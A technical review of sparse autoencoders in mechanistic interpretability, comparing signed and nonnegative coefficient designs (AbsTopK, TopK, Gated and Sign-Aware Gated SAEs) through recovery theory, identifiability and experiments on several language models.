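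When there are more directions (m) than dimensions (n), the coherence μ must be at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))), the Welch–Rankin bound given by Ivanitskiy and colleagues. For 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.0146, so the guarantee covers at most 34 active features. If the directions are random, their coherence is about 0.095, and the guarantee covers at most five.

A single antipodal pair raises μ to 1. The condition then requires k to be below 1, so it doesn't guarantee recovery of any nonzero code. This limit is correct for signed codes, as the example of a₁ = −0.5 shows, but stricter than necessary for nonnegative ones.

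We can see the difference by separating positive from negative inner products. Let μ₊ be the largest positive inner product and μ₋ the absolute size of the most negative one. Suppose k features are active at strength 1 and the network reads each feature with an inner product, a bias and a ReLU, as in the model that Ivanitskiy and colleagues study. An inactive feature then reads at most kμ₊ before the bias, and an active one reads at least 1 − (k − 1)μ₋. Some bias separates active from inactive features if

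kμ₊ + (k − 1)μ₋ < 1

If μ₊ and μ₋ both equal μ, the condition reduces to the coherence bound. For antipodal pairs that are perpendicular to each other, μ₊ = 0 and μ₋ = 1, so the condition guarantees recovery of any single active feature. Two active features can cancel only if they belong to the same pair.

A guarantee for every combination of features is therefore much stricter than one for typical combinations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same gap for well-spread directions without exact pairs. Their readout identifies every set of up to on the order of √n active features, but if each feature is active at random, the expected number of active features can be on the order of n/log m.

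Restricted isometry is a condition on larger groups of directions. D satisfies it at order k with distortion δ if

(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Da‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²

for every a with at most k nonzero entries. Levine states the main theorem: if the distortion at order 2k is below 1/√2, minimising the sum of absolute coefficients recovers every code with at most k active features. Random directions, suitably scaled, meet this condition with high probability once n exceeds a constant times k log(m/k).

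Two unit directions with cosine c give a distortion of at least |c|, so this theorem doesn't apply if even one pair has a cosine below −0.71. *Linear Program Relaxation of Sparse Nonnegative Recovery in Compressive Sensing Microarrays* defines restricted isometry constants for nonnegative codes, but an exact antipodal pair still violates a condition of this kind, because equal positive coefficients on the two directions cancel and give an activation of zero.

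### Counting the codes that can be recovered

We can ask what fraction of codes is recoverable, rather than requiring all of them to be. Donoho and Tanner (2006) note in *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization* that an exhaustive search for the code with the fewest active features is intractable. A linear programme takes much less computation. For one-sided features, it finds the nonnegative code that reproduces the activation and has the smallest sum. For signed features, it minimises the sum of absolute values.

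Whether the linear programme recovers a code depends on the faces of the convex hull of the directions or, for signed features, of the symmetric polytope. In the pentagon, five of the ten pairs of directions are edges, and the programme recovers any nonnegative code that uses one of these pairs. The other five pairs are diagonals through the interior, and any nonnegative code that uses one can be replaced by a code with a smaller sum of coefficients. For example, d₁ + d₃ equals 0.62d₂, so the programme returns 0.62d₂ instead.

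If the five features are signed, the symmetric polytope is a decagon. Its ten edges correspond to the two-feature sign patterns that the signed programme recovers, which are a quarter of the 40 possible (ten pairs with four sign choices each). The nonnegative programme recovers half of the ten pairs. Each edge of the decagon joins a positive direction to a negative one, so the signed programme never recovers a code with two positive coefficients. For example, it replaces d₁ + d₂ with −1.62d₄. If the features are one-sided, allowing negative coefficients therefore loses every two-feature code that the nonnegative programme recovers.

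Donoho and Tanner (2009) give the general rule in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*. D maps a simplex with m corners, one for each feature, into n dimensions. The fraction of k-feature nonnegative codes that the programme recovers equals the fraction of the simplex's k-corner faces that remain faces after the mapping. The same rule holds for signed codes, with the symmetric polytope in place of the simplex.

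Recovering every code with k active features requires a condition called neighbourliness. For nonnegative codes, every set of k directions must span a face of the hull, and that face must not contain the origin. For signed codes, every set of k corners of the symmetric polytope must span a face, unless the set includes a corner and its opposite. The triangle around the origin meets the nonnegative condition for k = 2, but the pentagon doesn't. An exact antipodal pair also violates the nonnegative condition, because the segment between its members passes through the origin. *Living on the edge* (2013) calls the largest k for which every code is recoverable the strong threshold, which is lower than the threshold for typical codes.

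For random Gaussian directions in high dimensions, Donoho and Tanner report a sharp transition. The recoverable fraction is close to 1 while k is below a threshold ρn and close to 0 above it. The factor ρ depends only on the ratio r = n/m and on whether the coefficients are signed:

ρ = max over z ≥ 0 of [1 − (κ/r)g(z)] / [1 + z² − κg(z)]

g(z) = (1 + z²)Φ(−z) − zφ(z)

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability, with κ = 1 for nonnegative codes and κ = 2 for signed ones. Evaluating the formula gives these thresholds:

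| Features per dimension | Nonnegative codes | Signed codes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.558n | 0.386n |
| 4 | 0.365n | 0.267n |
| 8 | 0.264n | 0.204n |

Nonnegativity therefore allows about 45% more active features when there are two features per dimension, and 29% more when there are eight. In 4,096 dimensions with 32,768 random directions, the thresholds are about 1,080 active features for nonnegative codes and 840 for signed ones. An SAE with 64 active latents is far below both, so the sign restriction would hardly matter at that sparsity if the directions were random and known.

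Donoho and Tanner tested whether these thresholds require Gaussian directions by running nearly three million optimisations on Gaussian matrices and eight other kinds. One of the other kinds had entries of only 0 and 1, so its columns shared a large common component. The results closely followed the Gaussian theory, and the remaining differences shrank as the matrices grew. The finding might still fail for a trained dictionary with many nearly parallel directions.

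### Do opposite directions harm identifiability?

These thresholds assume that we know the directions, but an SAE has to learn them. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when two SAEs trained on the same data must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the latents. They argue that nonnegative coefficients are an obstacle to this, because sign splitting can halve the dictionary's capacity and each pair it creates has a coherence close to 1, which rules out the classical guarantees.

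The other two obstacles they identify are dictionaries whose directions are poorly separated in general, and encoders too simple to find the best code. An SAE's one-step encoder may fail to find it even where a linear programme would succeed. Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that uses the same dictionary and reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

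Their positive result relaxes restricted isometry by testing only the latents active on either of two independently drawn inputs, rather than every small set of latents. If two SAEs satisfy this condition, reconstruct almost every input accurately, and activate their latents in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, then their dictionaries and codes approximately match, up to order and sign. The mismatch vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

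An exact antipodal pair still fails this relaxed condition, even if its two latents are never active together. If one input activates d and another activates −d, the test includes both directions. Equal coefficients on them cancel, so the distortion is at least 1.

But this cancellation can't confuse those two inputs if the codes are nonnegative. Suppose the first has coefficient s on d and the second has coefficient t on −d, with everything else equal. The difference between their activations is

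sd − t(−d) = (s + t)d

so the opposite directions move the activations further apart. Cancellation would require one of the two coefficients to be negative. For nonnegative codes, the pairs that make inputs hard to tell apart are near-duplicates, with cosines close to +1. Restricted isometry penalizes both kinds of pair equally because it allows coefficients of either sign.

The thresholds also suggest that opposite directions aren't harmful in themselves. With two signed features per dimension, the threshold is 0.386n. Splitting each feature by sign gives a nonnegative problem with four directions per dimension, in opposite pairs. The threshold for the same number of random, unpaired directions is only 0.365n, so the paired dictionary does slightly better, provided that the two directions in a pair are never active together.

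When both latents in an opposite pair are active, with coefficients s and t, the activation determines only s − t. If all 32,768 latents formed such pairs and 64 were active at random, about 6% of inputs would activate both members of at least one pair. When the pair is a single signed axis split in two, a penalty on the sum of the coefficients removes this overlap, because reducing both coefficients equally leaves the activation unchanged. TopK limits only the number of active latents and doesn't penalize the overlap directly. Neither method can recover s and t if the two latents represent separate features.

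The case for signed coefficients is therefore strongest when the features are signed. One latent then replaces two, and the classical theory applies. But if a network stores two unrelated one-sided features in opposite directions, a signed SAE can represent both with a single latent. Every training run might learn that same latent, which would satisfy Nelson and colleagues' definition, but the dictionary would still list the two features as one.

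Their synthetic test can't show which case real networks resemble. It generates data from 4,096 directions with signed coefficients. Sign splitting would require 8,192 latents, but the nonnegative SAE has only 4,096. That shortage, as well as any effect of opposite directions, could explain the SAE's poorer recovery. The results on real models are more mixed.

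## What happens when a sparse autoencoder is allowed negative coefficients?

The encoder determines the signs of an SAE's coefficients, so allowing negative ones means changing its nonlinearity. Zhu and colleagues derive the alternatives from sparse coding, as they do the ReLU. The general problem is to find the coefficients a that minimise

½‖x − (Da + b)‖² + λR(a)

where R is a penalty that favours sparse codes. The proximal gradient method lowers this total by alternating between a gradient step and a correction. With a step size of 1, the gradient step reduces the reconstruction error by moving from a to

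u = a + Dᵀ(x − b − Da)

The correction then replaces u with the coefficients v that minimise ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v), which stay near u but have a lower penalty. If a starts at zero, the gradient step gives u = Dᵀ(x − b). An SAE stops after one round and replaces Dᵀ with a trained matrix W and −Dᵀb with a trained bias c. The encoder's output before the nonlinearity is therefore u = Wx + c, and the nonlinearity is the correction, whose form depends only on the penalty.

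The earlier derivation of the ReLU encoder used the sum of absolute coefficients, which moves every output towards zero by λ. If R instead counts the nonzero coefficients, keeping an output u adds λ to the objective and setting it to zero adds ½u², so the best code keeps outputs with magnitude above √(2λ) and doesn't shrink them. R can also allow any code with at most k nonzero coefficients without penalty and forbid all others. Zeroing an output still adds ½u², so the best code keeps the k outputs with the largest magnitudes.

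All of these rules apply equally to u and −u. To get the usual SAE encoders, Zhu and colleagues add a term to R that is zero for nonnegative codes and infinite for any code with a negative entry.

| Penalty | With the nonnegativity term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| sum of absolute coefficients | ReLU with a bias of −λ | every output moves towards zero by λ |
| number of nonzero coefficients | JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ) | keeps outputs of either sign above that magnitude |
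| at most k nonzero coefficients | TopK | AbsTopK |

The derivation explains only the form of the encoder and can't determine which version suits a real network. Once training has changed W and c, the encoder no longer computes an exact gradient step for the SAE's own dictionary.

Suppose k = 2 and the encoder's outputs are (2.0, −3.0, 0.5, 1.2, −0.4). TopK returns (2.0, 0, 0, 1.2, 0), and AbsTopK returns (2.0, −3.0, 0, 0, 0). If the five directions are perpendicular and have unit length, and W = Dᵀ, the squared error from dropping the other three outputs is the sum of their squares, which is 9.41 for TopK and 1.85 for AbsTopK.

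If the TopK SAE has five more latents, one for the opposite of each direction, their outputs are (−2.0, 3.0, −0.5, −1.2, 0.4). The two largest of all ten outputs are then 3.0 and 2.0, so TopK makes the same reconstruction as AbsTopK. This is sign splitting again, so a TopK SAE with 2m latents can do whatever an AbsTopK SAE with m latents can. AbsTopK could therefore allow a smaller dictionary, or a better one at the same width.

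### AbsTopK in four language models

Zhu and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each SAE had 16 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, and the largest k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions, from 51 in Pythia-70M to 256 in Qwen3-4B. They measured each SAE's reconstruction error and how well the language model still predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the activation. AbsTopK did best on both measures for most models and sparsity levels.

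They also ran six tasks from SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, at two layers of each model. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. One loss was at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to classify texts. AbsTopK scored 0.81 and TopK scored 0.84. The results have no error bars, so small differences like this one are hard to interpret.

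AbsTopK scored highest at all eight layers on two tasks that involve zeroing latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. Zeroing the latents related to gender should remove the bias, and the score is the share of the possible improvement achieved. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK scored 0.35 and TopK 0.26. Targeted probe perturbation zeroes the latents for one class and checks that only that class's classifier gets worse. At the same layer, AbsTopK scored 0.36 and TopK 0.31 on this task. Some of this advantage may come from how the tests count latents, since zeroing one signed latent removes both ends of an axis, which would require zeroing two latents if the axis were split into a pair.

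Zhu and colleagues tested steering by trying to make models respond more safely to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, without lowering their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They compared the SAEs with difference-in-means, which needs labelled examples. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks.

| Model and layer | Test | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
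|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
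| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK beat both nonnegative SAEs in every row, with gains over TopK of 0.4 to 3.1 points on HarmBench and 0.7 to 2.5 on MMLU. It beat difference-in-means on HarmBench at only one of the four layers, and on MMLU the two were within 0.3 points of each other.

These scores don't show that the steering needed negative coefficients. Making a model respond more safely takes a push in only one direction. A researcher can also set a nonnegative latent to a negative value by hand, as the SAEBench unlearning task does. AbsTopK may have done better because it learned a better direction, which would help whichever sign the steering uses.

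### A gate with two sides

AbsTopK keeps exactly k latents active on every input. Wieciech and colleagues designed a signed SAE in which that number can vary, the Sign-Aware Gated SAE. It extends the Gated SAE, a nonnegative design that computes separately whether a latent is active and how strong its coefficient is. Penalties on the absolute size of coefficients make every active coefficient too small. The Gated SAE avoids this by applying its sparsity penalty only to the part that determines whether a latent is active.

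For each latent, the signed version computes t = d·(x − b), which measures how far the centred activation extends along the latent's direction. A gate value π = αt + β then determines the sign of the coefficient:

a = ReLU(g⁺t + m) if π > δ⁺

a = −ReLU(−g⁻t + m) if π < −δ⁻

a = 0 otherwise

The latent stays inactive when t is in the dead zone between −δ⁻ and δ⁺. Outside it, the gains g⁺ and g⁻ and the shift m set the size of the coefficient. Positive and negative coefficients use the same direction d. In the simplest case, α, both gains and both thresholds are 1, and β and m are 0. Values of 0.6, 1.4 and −2 for t then give coefficients of 0, 1.4 and −2. Moving each value towards zero by up to 1, as a penalty on absolute size would, instead gives 0, 0.4 and −1.

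The gate only switches latents on and off, so it gets little training signal from the reconstruction error. Training therefore adds a second reconstruction, with the dictionary held fixed, in which each coefficient is the amount by which a gate value exceeds its threshold. When Wieciech and colleagues removed this step, about 98% of latents died and only about two were active per token.

The separate thresholds are redundant, because replacing both with their average and subtracting (δ⁺ − δ⁻)/2 from β gives exactly the same gate. Separate gains made little difference. In one test, a version with one threshold and one gain per latent reconstructed 71.93% of the activations' variance (R²), compared with 71.69% for the full version. Wieciech and colleagues recommend the simpler version.

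The researchers estimate that a signed dictionary needs only H(1 − p/2) latents, where p is the share of features in exactly opposite pairs. This estimate leaves out the three parameters that the full version adds to each latent. In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, the full version saves parameters overall if p is above 6/2,051, or about 0.3%. The true p is unknown. As a rough guide, the researchers counted latents that used both signs often enough to calibrate each sign, and found between 4% and 77% of latents did, depending on the layer and the width of the SAE. But this count also includes latents that use their two signs for unrelated features.

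When one signed latent represents two features, the reconstruction error depends on the angle between them. Suppose two equally important features are never active together and their unit directions have a cosine c that is zero or negative. The best single line for representing both loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. This loss is zero for exact opposites and half for perpendicular features. A signed SAE with too few latents may incur some of this loss to cover more features.

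### Synthetic axes

Wieciech and colleagues first tested the design on data with known signed features. They placed 128 axes in 512 dimensions. Each axis was active on 5% of inputs and positive on 70% of those, with different distributions of strength for the two signs. To check the coefficients, they calculated, separately for each sign, the factor that best rescales an SAE's estimates to the true values. The ideal factor is 1, and a factor above 1 means the estimates are too small.

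| SAE | Latents | Squared error | Factor for positive values | Factor for negative values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, nonnegative | 128 | 0.01298 | 0.588 | −0.051 |
| Gated, nonnegative | 256 | 0.00996 | 1.017 | 1.037 |
| Signed, with shrinkage | 128 | 0.01109 | 1.243 | 1.256 |
| Sign-Aware Gated | 128 | 0.00996 | 1.039 | 1.055 |

With 128 latents, the nonnegative SAE did not have enough latents to give every axis a pair, and it largely failed on negative values. Doubling its width fixed this. The Sign-Aware Gated SAE matched the wider SAE with half as many latents, as the width formula predicts for p = 1. Allowing negative coefficients was not enough on its own, because the signed SAE with shrinkage still underestimated values at both ends of the axes.

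Another synthetic test shows a limit to this saving. It placed 16 pairs of opposite directions in a plane, where they overlapped heavily. When two or more pairs were active at a time, fewer than 5% of pairs had a single latent that tracked both ends correctly. Any two pairs span the plane, so the data give little indication of which pairs were active. A real layer has far more dimensions but also far more features, and Wieciech and colleagues don't claim that the clean result carries over to it.

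### Half the latents in real models

In their main experiment, Wieciech and colleagues compared a signed SAE with 16,384 latents to Gated SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768. All had an average of 64 active latents per token, and each result is a mean over three random starts. The experiment used the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, two open language models with 2,048 dimensions per layer. In each model, it covered the outputs of the feed-forward (MLP) and attention blocks, and the residual stream, which is the running total that both blocks add to.

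The table shows the signed SAE's R² minus that of each Gated SAE. It also shows the approximate number of live latents in each SAE, calculated from the reported share of dead latents.

| Site | R² difference, same width | R² difference, double width | Live latents, signed | Live, Gated 16,384 | Live, Gated 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.017 | +0.016 | 16,400 | 8,600 | 8,600 |
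| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −0.008 | 7,000 | 2,700 | 2,600 |
| Pythia-1B, residual | +0.0001 | +0.0005 | 16,400 | 16,100 | 15,000 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.013 | +0.022 | 16,400 | 7,900 | 5,900 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.006 | −0.007 | 11,100 | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual | −0.002 | −0.001 | 13,800 | 15,500 | 14,200 |

The signed SAE did better on both MLP outputs, slightly worse on both attention outputs and about the same in the residual streams. At other sparsity levels, it always matched or beat the double-width Gated SAE at three of the six sites, and it was never more than 0.025 behind at the other three. Its share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower than the double-width SAE's.

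Doubling the width of the Gated SAE added almost no live latents at any site, and at three sites it clearly reduced their number. The double-width SAE therefore had far fewer than 32,768 live nonnegative features. The results show that the signed design keeps more of its latents in use under this training procedure, but not that 16,384 signed latents can replace 32,768 live nonnegative ones.

One reason may be that the gate is two-sided. A strong mean that leaves a ReLU latent dead would activate a signed latent on its negative side, so the latent could keep learning. But more live latents don't guarantee a better reconstruction. At the attention sites, the signed SAE had 2.6 to 6 times as many live latents as either Gated SAE, yet its reconstruction was slightly worse.

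On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, with 32,768 latents, AbsTopK, which allows negative coefficients, had no dead latents but an R² of 0.666. The nonnegative Gated SAE reached 0.711 with 74% of its latents dead, and the Sign-Aware Gated SAE reached 0.741. These SAEs differ in more than their signs, because AbsTopK has a separate encoder matrix while both gated designs reuse the dictionary as their encoder. The comparison also leaves out an ordinary TopK SAE, so we can't tell from it whether signs help or hurt that design.

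The signed design was also unstable at one site, the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. The version with 32,768 latents had an R² of about −0.01 with 64 active latents per token, and −4.3 at its worst sparsity setting. A negative R² means the reconstruction is worse than using the mean for every input. The other SAEs at that site all reached at least 0.99 with 64 active latents.

Wieciech and colleagues traced the collapse to the thresholds, which stay fixed for the first 80,000 of 450,000 training steps. Reconstruction typically broke down within about ten steps of when training began updating them. Starting these updates earlier didn't help, and all 12 new test runs collapsed. Many half-width trial runs failed too, but no run collapsed if training reset the thresholds of dead latents. The published half-width SAE used these resets, unlike the published full-width one, so its smaller width doesn't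 explain its stability.

### The same change with a different result

Nelson and colleagues compared TopK and AbsTopK using the same training procedure, with 4,096 latents and k = 40 throughout. They generated synthetic data from signed directions that were either independent and random or drawn from clusters, which made some of them similar. They took real activations from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model.

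They also trained each SAE several times from different random starts and matched the latents between runs. Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched directions. Code overlap is the number of matched latents active in both runs on the same input, divided by the number active in at least one. Code difference also accounts for coefficient sizes, and lower is better.

| Data | SAE | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap | Code difference |
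|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.882 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.557 |
| Synthetic, clustered | TopK | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.840 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.637 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 |

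Nelson and colleagues report an improvement of around 30–40% on synthetic data, but the values in their table correspond to reductions of 29% for independent directions and 15% for clustered ones. Some improvement was likely in any case, because the nonnegative SAE had too few latents to use separate ones for the positive and negative coefficients of every direction.

On real activations, allowing negative coefficients made the SAEs slightly less accurate but more consistent between runs. AbsTopK's error was 7% higher than TopK's in Pythia-160M and 8% higher in DINOv2. The consistency of its dictionaries and codes improved a lot for Pythia-160M, where code overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and a little for DINOv2.

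The SAEBench results for Pythia-160M also conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues. TopK scored higher than AbsTopK on spurious correlation removal (0.381 against 0.330) and targeted probe perturbation (0.043 against 0.031), and the two were almost equal on sparse probing (0.909 against 0.906). Nelson and colleagues suggest that spurious correlation removal may favour TopK because the test sets latents to zero, which clearly means "absent" for a nonnegative feature. Wieciech and colleagues avoided both this test and targeted probe perturbation, which also zeroes latents, because a 2026 audit had questioned the reliability of the two tests.

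### How a more flexible code can do worse

Any code that a TopK SAE produces is also a valid AbsTopK code, so with an ideal encoder, AbsTopK could never have a higher error than TopK at the same width and k. Its higher error on real activations must come from the encoder or from training, and the encoder has a weakness when features are one-sided.

Suppose three one-sided features have directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and d₃ = (0, 0, 1). The first is active at strength 4 and the third at strength 1, so the activation is (4, 0, 1). An encoder that takes inner products with the directions outputs 4, −2.4 and 1. With k = 2, TopK keeps 4 and 1 and reconstructs the activation exactly. AbsTopK keeps 4 and −2.4 and reconstructs the activation as (5.44, −1.92, 0), with a squared error of 6.76.

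The output of −2.4 is interference from d₁. TopK discards negative interference, while AbsTopK can keep it as if it were a strong negative feature, which uses up one of the k places. Training can adjust the encoder to reduce such errors and could remove them in this small example, but a linear encoder can't cancel all interference at once when features are in superposition. If many features in Pythia-160M and DINOv2 are one-sided, this interference could explain why AbsTopK had higher error on those models and lower error on signed synthetic data. Nelson and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

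Nelson and colleagues reduced the error by replacing the encoder's single step with five, each of which can correct the previous code. Their SAE also had a penalty to keep directions used together well separated. The error fell from 0.179 to 0.148 in Pythia-160M and from 0.237 to 0.191 in DINOv2, below TopK's in both models. Consistency between runs got worse, with a code overlap of 0.375 in Pythia-160M. They didn't give a nonnegative SAE the same encoder, so the signs may have contributed nothing to the lower error.

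Weak encoders can't fully explain the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues, who also used a single-step encoder but found lower errors for AbsTopK on real activations. The training procedures also differ. Nelson and colleagues normalise the activations, start the bias at their geometric median, initialise the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder, and add a loss that prevents dead latents. Zhu and colleagues don't mention doing any of this. They also used fewer tokens, about 123 million compared with Nelson and colleagues' 512 million for Pythia-160M, and dictionaries three times as wide relative to the layer.

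Dead latents are one possible cause of AbsTopK's advantage over TopK. If many latents in a TopK SAE die while those in an AbsTopK SAE stay alive, the AbsTopK SAE will look better, as in the comparison with Gated SAEs. A loss that prevents dead latents would then remove most of the advantage. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many latents died, so we can't tell from their published results whether this happened.

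### What to hold equal

A signed SAE has more codes to choose from than a nonnegative SAE with the same width and k. An SAE with m latents can activate k of them in C(m, k) ways, and allowing either sign multiplies this number by 2ᵏ. With the 40 active latents that Nelson and colleagues used, this factor is about a trillion. Storing the signs takes one extra bit per active latent. A signed SAE's lower error at equal width may therefore reflect only the larger choice of codes.

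Doubling the width of the nonnegative SAE almost exactly makes up for this. The wider SAE has C(2m, k) patterns, including every pattern of the signed SAE. For m = 4,096 and k = 40, that is only about 10% more patterns than the signed SAE has. But the wider SAE also has about twice as many parameters, and its directions don't have to come in opposite pairs, so the comparison favours it unless most features are signed.

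Zhu et al. and Nelson et al. compared SAEs only at equal width. Wieciech et al. included a double-width SAE, but most of its extra latents were effectively unused. They also chose the signed SAE's starting thresholds separately for each site, a setting the Gated SAE doesn't have.

The choice of test data can also favour one kind of SAE. In another experiment, Wieciech and colleagues simulated 1,024 sensors and asked SAEs to detect shifts in either direction along 128 lines. The signed SAE detected more than 99% of the shifts with a false alarm rate of 1%, while nonnegative SAEs detected hardly any. But the lines came from another signed SAE trained on the same kind of data. On random lines, all the SAEs did little better than chance, including nonnegative ones twice as wide.

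A more informative experiment would train one AbsTopK SAE with m latents and two TopK SAEs, with m and 2m latents, using the same procedure and checking that nearly all latents stay alive. If features are mostly signed axes, AbsTopK should perform nearly as well as the wider TopK SAE. If they are mostly one-sided and don't come in opposite pairs, it should perform more like the narrower one, and might do worse because of negative interference.

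## Do the two signs of one direction carry opposite meanings?

The two signs of a latent in a signed SAE need not have opposite meanings, because training rewards only sparse and accurate reconstruction. The positive side could mean "hot" and the negative side "cold", or the two could be unrelated, such as "elephant" and "tax law". The argument that opposite signs carry opposite meanings began with word vectors.

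### What word pairs can show

In some older language systems, which give every word one fixed vector, king − man + woman is close to queen. Zhu and colleagues cite this analogy as evidence that many features have two opposite ends. Their example of a coefficient whose sign decides between "king" and "queen" comes from *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which formally treats binary concepts.

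The analogy is weaker evidence for signed features than it seems. Suppose first that gender is one signed feature with direction g, and that r and p are the rest of the meaning of "king" and "man":

king = r + g, queen = r − g, man = p + g, woman = p − g

Then king − man + woman = r − g, which is exactly queen. Now suppose instead that gender consists of two one-sided features, with directions m for male and f for female:

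king = r + m, queen = r + f, man = p + m, woman = p + f

The same sum gives r + f, which is again exactly queen, whatever the angle between m and f. The analogy shows that the step from male to female is the same for different words, which is consistent with both models. Difference-in-means can't distinguish the models either, because it too uses only the difference between the two ends.

A neutral word such as "monarch" can separate the two models. Both would represent it as r. In the signed model, r is the midpoint between "king" and "queen". With two detectors, the midpoint is r + (m + f)/2, which equals r only if m and f have opposite directions and equal strengths. A test would need many such triples, because "monarch" also differs from "king" in tone and frequency.

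### One latent for "man" and "woman"

Zhu and colleagues give one example of a bipolar feature in a language model, latent 15,741 of an AbsTopK SAE. They generated pairs of sentences that differ in a single word and found that the latent's coefficient is positive at "man" and negative at "woman". Their slides for a 2026 conference talk show three such pairs. One describes a man "focused on her work", because the swap changes only one word. The mismatched pronoun doesn't affect the coefficient at "man", because the model processes text from left to right and "her" comes later.

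The matched sentences control for topic, position and all the earlier words, so none of these can explain the change of sign. But Zhu and colleagues don't say how they chose this latent from more than 15,000, and they don't report its coefficient on neutral words such as "person". If its sign in each of the six sentences were a coin toss, it would separate the two words perfectly with probability 2/2⁶, or 1/32. Three pairs are therefore weak evidence if someone searched many latents for the pattern. If the pattern isn't due to chance, the example shows that such a latent can exist, but not how common such latents are.

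### How many latents use both signs

Wieciech and colleagues offer a much larger sample from their Sign-Aware Gated SAEs. As mentioned in the previous section, 4% to 77% of latents used both signs, depending on the SAE. Each of these latents had at least 32 positive and 32 negative tokens in held-out text. The lowest share came from a full-width SAE on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, and the highest from a half-width SAE on the same model's MLP output.

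They also scored how unevenly each live latent's activations split between positive and negative. The table compares their half-width SAEs with AbsTopK SAEs of the same width. "Balanced" latents have an imbalance score below 0.3.

| Site | Both signs, Sign-Aware | Both signs, AbsTopK | Balanced, Sign-Aware | Balanced, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | 28% | 100% | 6% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B, attention | 14% | 90% | 5% | 71% |
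| Pythia-1B, residual | 48% | 100% | 10% | 88% |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | 77% | 100% | 28% | 96% |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | 32% | 100% | 12% | 72% |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual | 8% | 100% | 4% | 88% |

Both kinds of SAE were trained on the same activations, so the large gap between them must come from the SAEs themselves. AbsTopK has no dead zone, so it can keep negative interference from other features as if it were a negative feature. A latent that uses both signs is not, by itself, evidence that the network has a signed feature.

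Wieciech and colleagues therefore describe the share as a measure of how the SAE uses its capacity, not of meaning. They also warn that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of opposite features. It rises when unrelated features occupy the same latent, and it falls when the SAE gives true opposites separate latents or when one of the opposites is too rare to reach 32 tokens.

A second count covered the 64 latents with the largest coefficients at each site, in one full-width SAE per site. A latent counted as bipolar if the peak on its weaker side was at least a third of the peak on its stronger side. There were 12 such latents in the attention output of Pythia-1B, five in its residual stream and three in the attention output of SmolLM3-3B. The other three sites had at most one each, including the MLP output of SmolLM3-3B, the site with the largest share of latents that used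 both signs.

This rule also does not depend on meaning, and the published examples are not obvious opposites. One latent is positive on text about education reform groups and negative on text about Rupert Murdoch's media. Another is positive on punctuation that ends a clause in expository prose and negative in the middle of dialogue. Wieciech and colleagues selected these examples by hand, and an AI assistant wrote the descriptions without blinding.

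Some of the 64 latents were active almost entirely on the negative side, including one in SmolLM3-3B that responds to video-game dialogue. A signed SAE can reverse both a direction and its coefficients without changing the reconstruction, so an ordinary one-sided feature can end up with only negative coefficients.

### A blinded test for opposite meanings

To test meaning directly, Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 latents that used both signs, 25 from each of the six sites. They spread the sample across different firing rates, degrees of imbalance and levels of calibration quality, and fixed the random seed before looking at any text.

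For each latent, they collected 12 passages per side, the eight with the strongest coefficients and four chosen at random from the rest. They marked the activating token in each passage but left out coefficients and labels. Two language models, acting as independent judges, described each side and then classed the two sides as opposite, related but not opposite, unrelated, or impossible to classify. Each judge saw the items in a different random order, with the two sides swapped at random.

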